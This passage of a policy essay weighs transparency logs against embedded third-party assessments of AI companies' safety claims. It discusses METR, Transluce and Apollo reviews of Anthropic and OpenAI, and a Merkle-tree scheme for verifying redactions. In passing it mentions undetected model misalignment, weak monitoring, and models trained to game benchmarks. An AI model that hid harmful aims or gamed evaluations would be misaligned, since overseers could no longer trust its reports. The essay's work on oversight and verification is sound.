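A transparency log helps mainly with enforcement. It stops a company from revising its description after a complaint, and it could make an insider's evidence much stronger. Suppose an employee leaks Brightwater's real list of datasets and Brightwater calls it a forgery. If the list and the random number used to hide it match a commitment in the log, the denial fails. But if Brightwater had logged a sanitised list, the mismatch would seem to support its denial. A log doesn't fix a badly chosen disclosure, and it might make the impact gap worse if customers stop asking questions because they see the word "verified".

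Providers are also likely to log what is easy and flattering. Hashing a server program takes little work and is rarely embarrassing, but listing every safety test that went badly would take more work and could embarrass the provider. A company could fill a log with valid proofs about its servers without publishing any evidence about whether its models are safe.

Computers can't check many of the most important safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having harmful aims that nobody has detected, across many situations) is "very unlikely", and that the company's analysis of possible threats is "sufficient". A log could show what the report said and when, but judging whether it is right requires a knowledgeable person to weigh a large amount of evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues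 that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Even good benchmark scores are hard to interpret, since training may have taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

### Assessors inside the company

If safety depends on judgement, it may be better to let qualified outsiders see the evidence than to publish hashes of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".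 The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A log of hashes would not have revealed that weakness, because the reviewers had to read and understand the examples to find it. Yet they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

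METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data about how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

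OpenAI has gone further by bringing assessors into its offices. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They are to examine how well the company's models are aligned and whether its monitoring works. The terms differ between assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full list of terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

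Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

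In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

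The company being assessed also shapes the rules. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a list of areas and principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but it also gives the company time to prepare its answer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments instead of short visits, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

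Even with these restrictions, the assessors can learn things that a log can't show. They can ask why a test was dropped, or notice that a monitoring system doesn't cover the most worrying kind of behaviour. But the public has to take their findings on trust, and transparency logs are supposed to reduce the need for that.

### Logging what the assessors saw

The two methods can support each other, because an assessment is much more useful later if everyone can tell what the assessors examined. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to be similar to the second, though not necessarily word for word. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of an Anthropic report, one of the text it had first received and one that anticipated changes. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the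 report's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".

If Anthropic had logged a commitment to each version, readers could later confirm which text each criticism referred to. If it had also logged a commitment to the raw survey answers, anyone who later received those answers could have checked the count.

A log can also make redactions harder to abuse. Say an assessor has finished a report on Brightwater with 200 paragraphs:

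1. The assessor mixes a different random number into each paragraph, hashes it, and builds a Merkle tree from the 200 hashes.
2. Before sending Brightwater the draft, the assessor logs the root, which reveals nothing about the text.
3. Brightwater asks for 12 paragraphs to be removed.
4. The assessor publishes the other 188 with their random numbers, and only the hashes of the missing 12.

Anyone can rebuild the root and confirm that the public version is the original with exactly 12 paragraphs missing. If a court or regulator later obtains one of the missing paragraphs with its random number, it can check that the paragraph is genuine. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes, but readers can't check this. If the draft had been logged, the reviewers could prove it by releasing the original. The procedure can't help if the assessor softens the report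 before logging it, perhaps hoping to be invited back.

A provider can also log the evidence. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results. METR will sample saved copies of the model and transcripts from that run. If OpenAI had logged numbered hashes of these files during training, METR could check that nobody had altered or removed any before it chose its sample. METR would still see only the run that the agreement covers.

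Kamimura's rule that every attempt must have one outcome may suit requests for access better than requests for images. Transluce plans to report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined. If each assessor logged a commitment to every request on the day it was made, the log would show which requests went unanswered. The provider couldn't keep a request out of the log by staying silent, because the assessor writes the first entry.
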